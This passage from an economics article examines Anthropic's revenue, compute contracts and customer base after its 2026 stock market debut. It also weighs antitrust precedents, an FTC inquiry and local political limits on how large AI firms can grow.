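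Its contracts also hint at what it expects. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895 billion comes to about $90 billion a year. That would support revenue of roughly $155 billion, a little over twice the current level, if computing keeps its third-quarter share of costs. The company can sign more contracts, and cheaper computing would support more sales. But it can't easily shrink its existing contracts. Among those examined in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), about 70% of the value is non-cancellable.

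The best reason to expect faster growth is that AI firms are automating AI research. Rijo reported that Anthropic thinks it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If it does, its models could learn new kinds of work more quickly, though its main competitors are automating research too.

### How broad is the business?

Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That valuation makes sense only if the company becomes far larger, which will be hard with today's products. Its revenue comes mainly from subscriptions and customers' use of its models, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). Much of the growth comes from businesses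 that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic lists its industry code on the cover of its filing as 7372, the code for packaged software.

Anthropic's customers are much more varied than its products. More than half of the Fortune 500 and more than 30% of the world's 2,000 largest companies each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, Financial Express reported. About 11,900 customers spend that much and provide 74% of its revenue, and some 40 million smaller ones provide the rest, according to Sacra. The United States alone has around six million firms with employees, so nearly all of them spend little or nothing with Anthropic.

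An AI firm can also sell to companies in every industry without doing most of their work. A bank that uses Claude to write code is buying help with one part of banking. In a survey by PYMNTS, 95% of financial companies reported broad use of newer AI in their data and technology work, but a majority of them used it in only 27 of the 75 tasks the survey tracked. Estevao, also citing company surveys, concluded that many firms are experimenting with AI but fewer use it at scale. AI sales have room to grow in the remaining tasks if the models can do them.

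No leading AI developer appears to earn much from running businesses in other sectors with its own AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the furthest along. Its Waymo cars provided about 15 million driverless taxi rides in 2025. At $20 each, those rides would bring in $300 million, less than a thousandth of Alphabet's revenue. Its drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, has signed large deals with pharmaceutical firms but has no approved medicine to sell. SpaceX earns money from rockets and satellite internet, but it built those businesses before it bought an AI developer.

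AI revenue has grown extremely fast, but mostly within one kind of business, which fits Hanson's view. This pattern doesn't refute his critics, because a company can earn its first $100 billion from programming and then move into other sectors.

### Antitrust and politics

US law allows companies to be large. A firm that gains a monopoly by offering a better product can usually keep it, but it can't protect the monopoly by shutting out competitors. The government can also challenge mergers that would substantially reduce competition. These rules restrict a firm that buys its rivals much more than one that expands by itself.

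The government has also sometimes tried to stop firms from expanding into unrelated industries. In 1969 the Justice Department sued to stop acquisitions by ITT, a telephone company that had bought hundreds of businesses, from hotels to bakeries. ITT settled in 1971 and agreed to sell several of them, including the car-rental company Avis. Courts and officials have since become less worried about mergers between unrelated businesses, but the law used against ITT is still in force.

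Antitrust cases are slow. The suit that broke up Standard Oil took about five years, and the one that broke up AT&T took ten. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020. In 2025 the judge ordered it to share some data with competitors and restricted its exclusive contracts, but let it keep its Chrome browser. A firm on the fastest path in the table would go from 1% of world output to half in about three years, less time than any of these cases took, while a firm growing at Amazon's pace would take decades, giving regulators more time to act.

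Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. They also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer-protection law, warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder to switch cloud supplier. They also warned that the cloud companies could learn sensitive information about the developers.

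In September 2026, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Axios said it was about AI safety. The inquiry may end without a case or have no effect on how large the companies can become.

Voters may limit AI firms' growth sooner than courts do. The Korea Times wrote that AI had arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres win a wave of victories in the November midterm elections. AI firms and their suppliers need planning permission and grid connections wherever they build, and a local government can refuse a data centre without proving that anyone has a monopoly.
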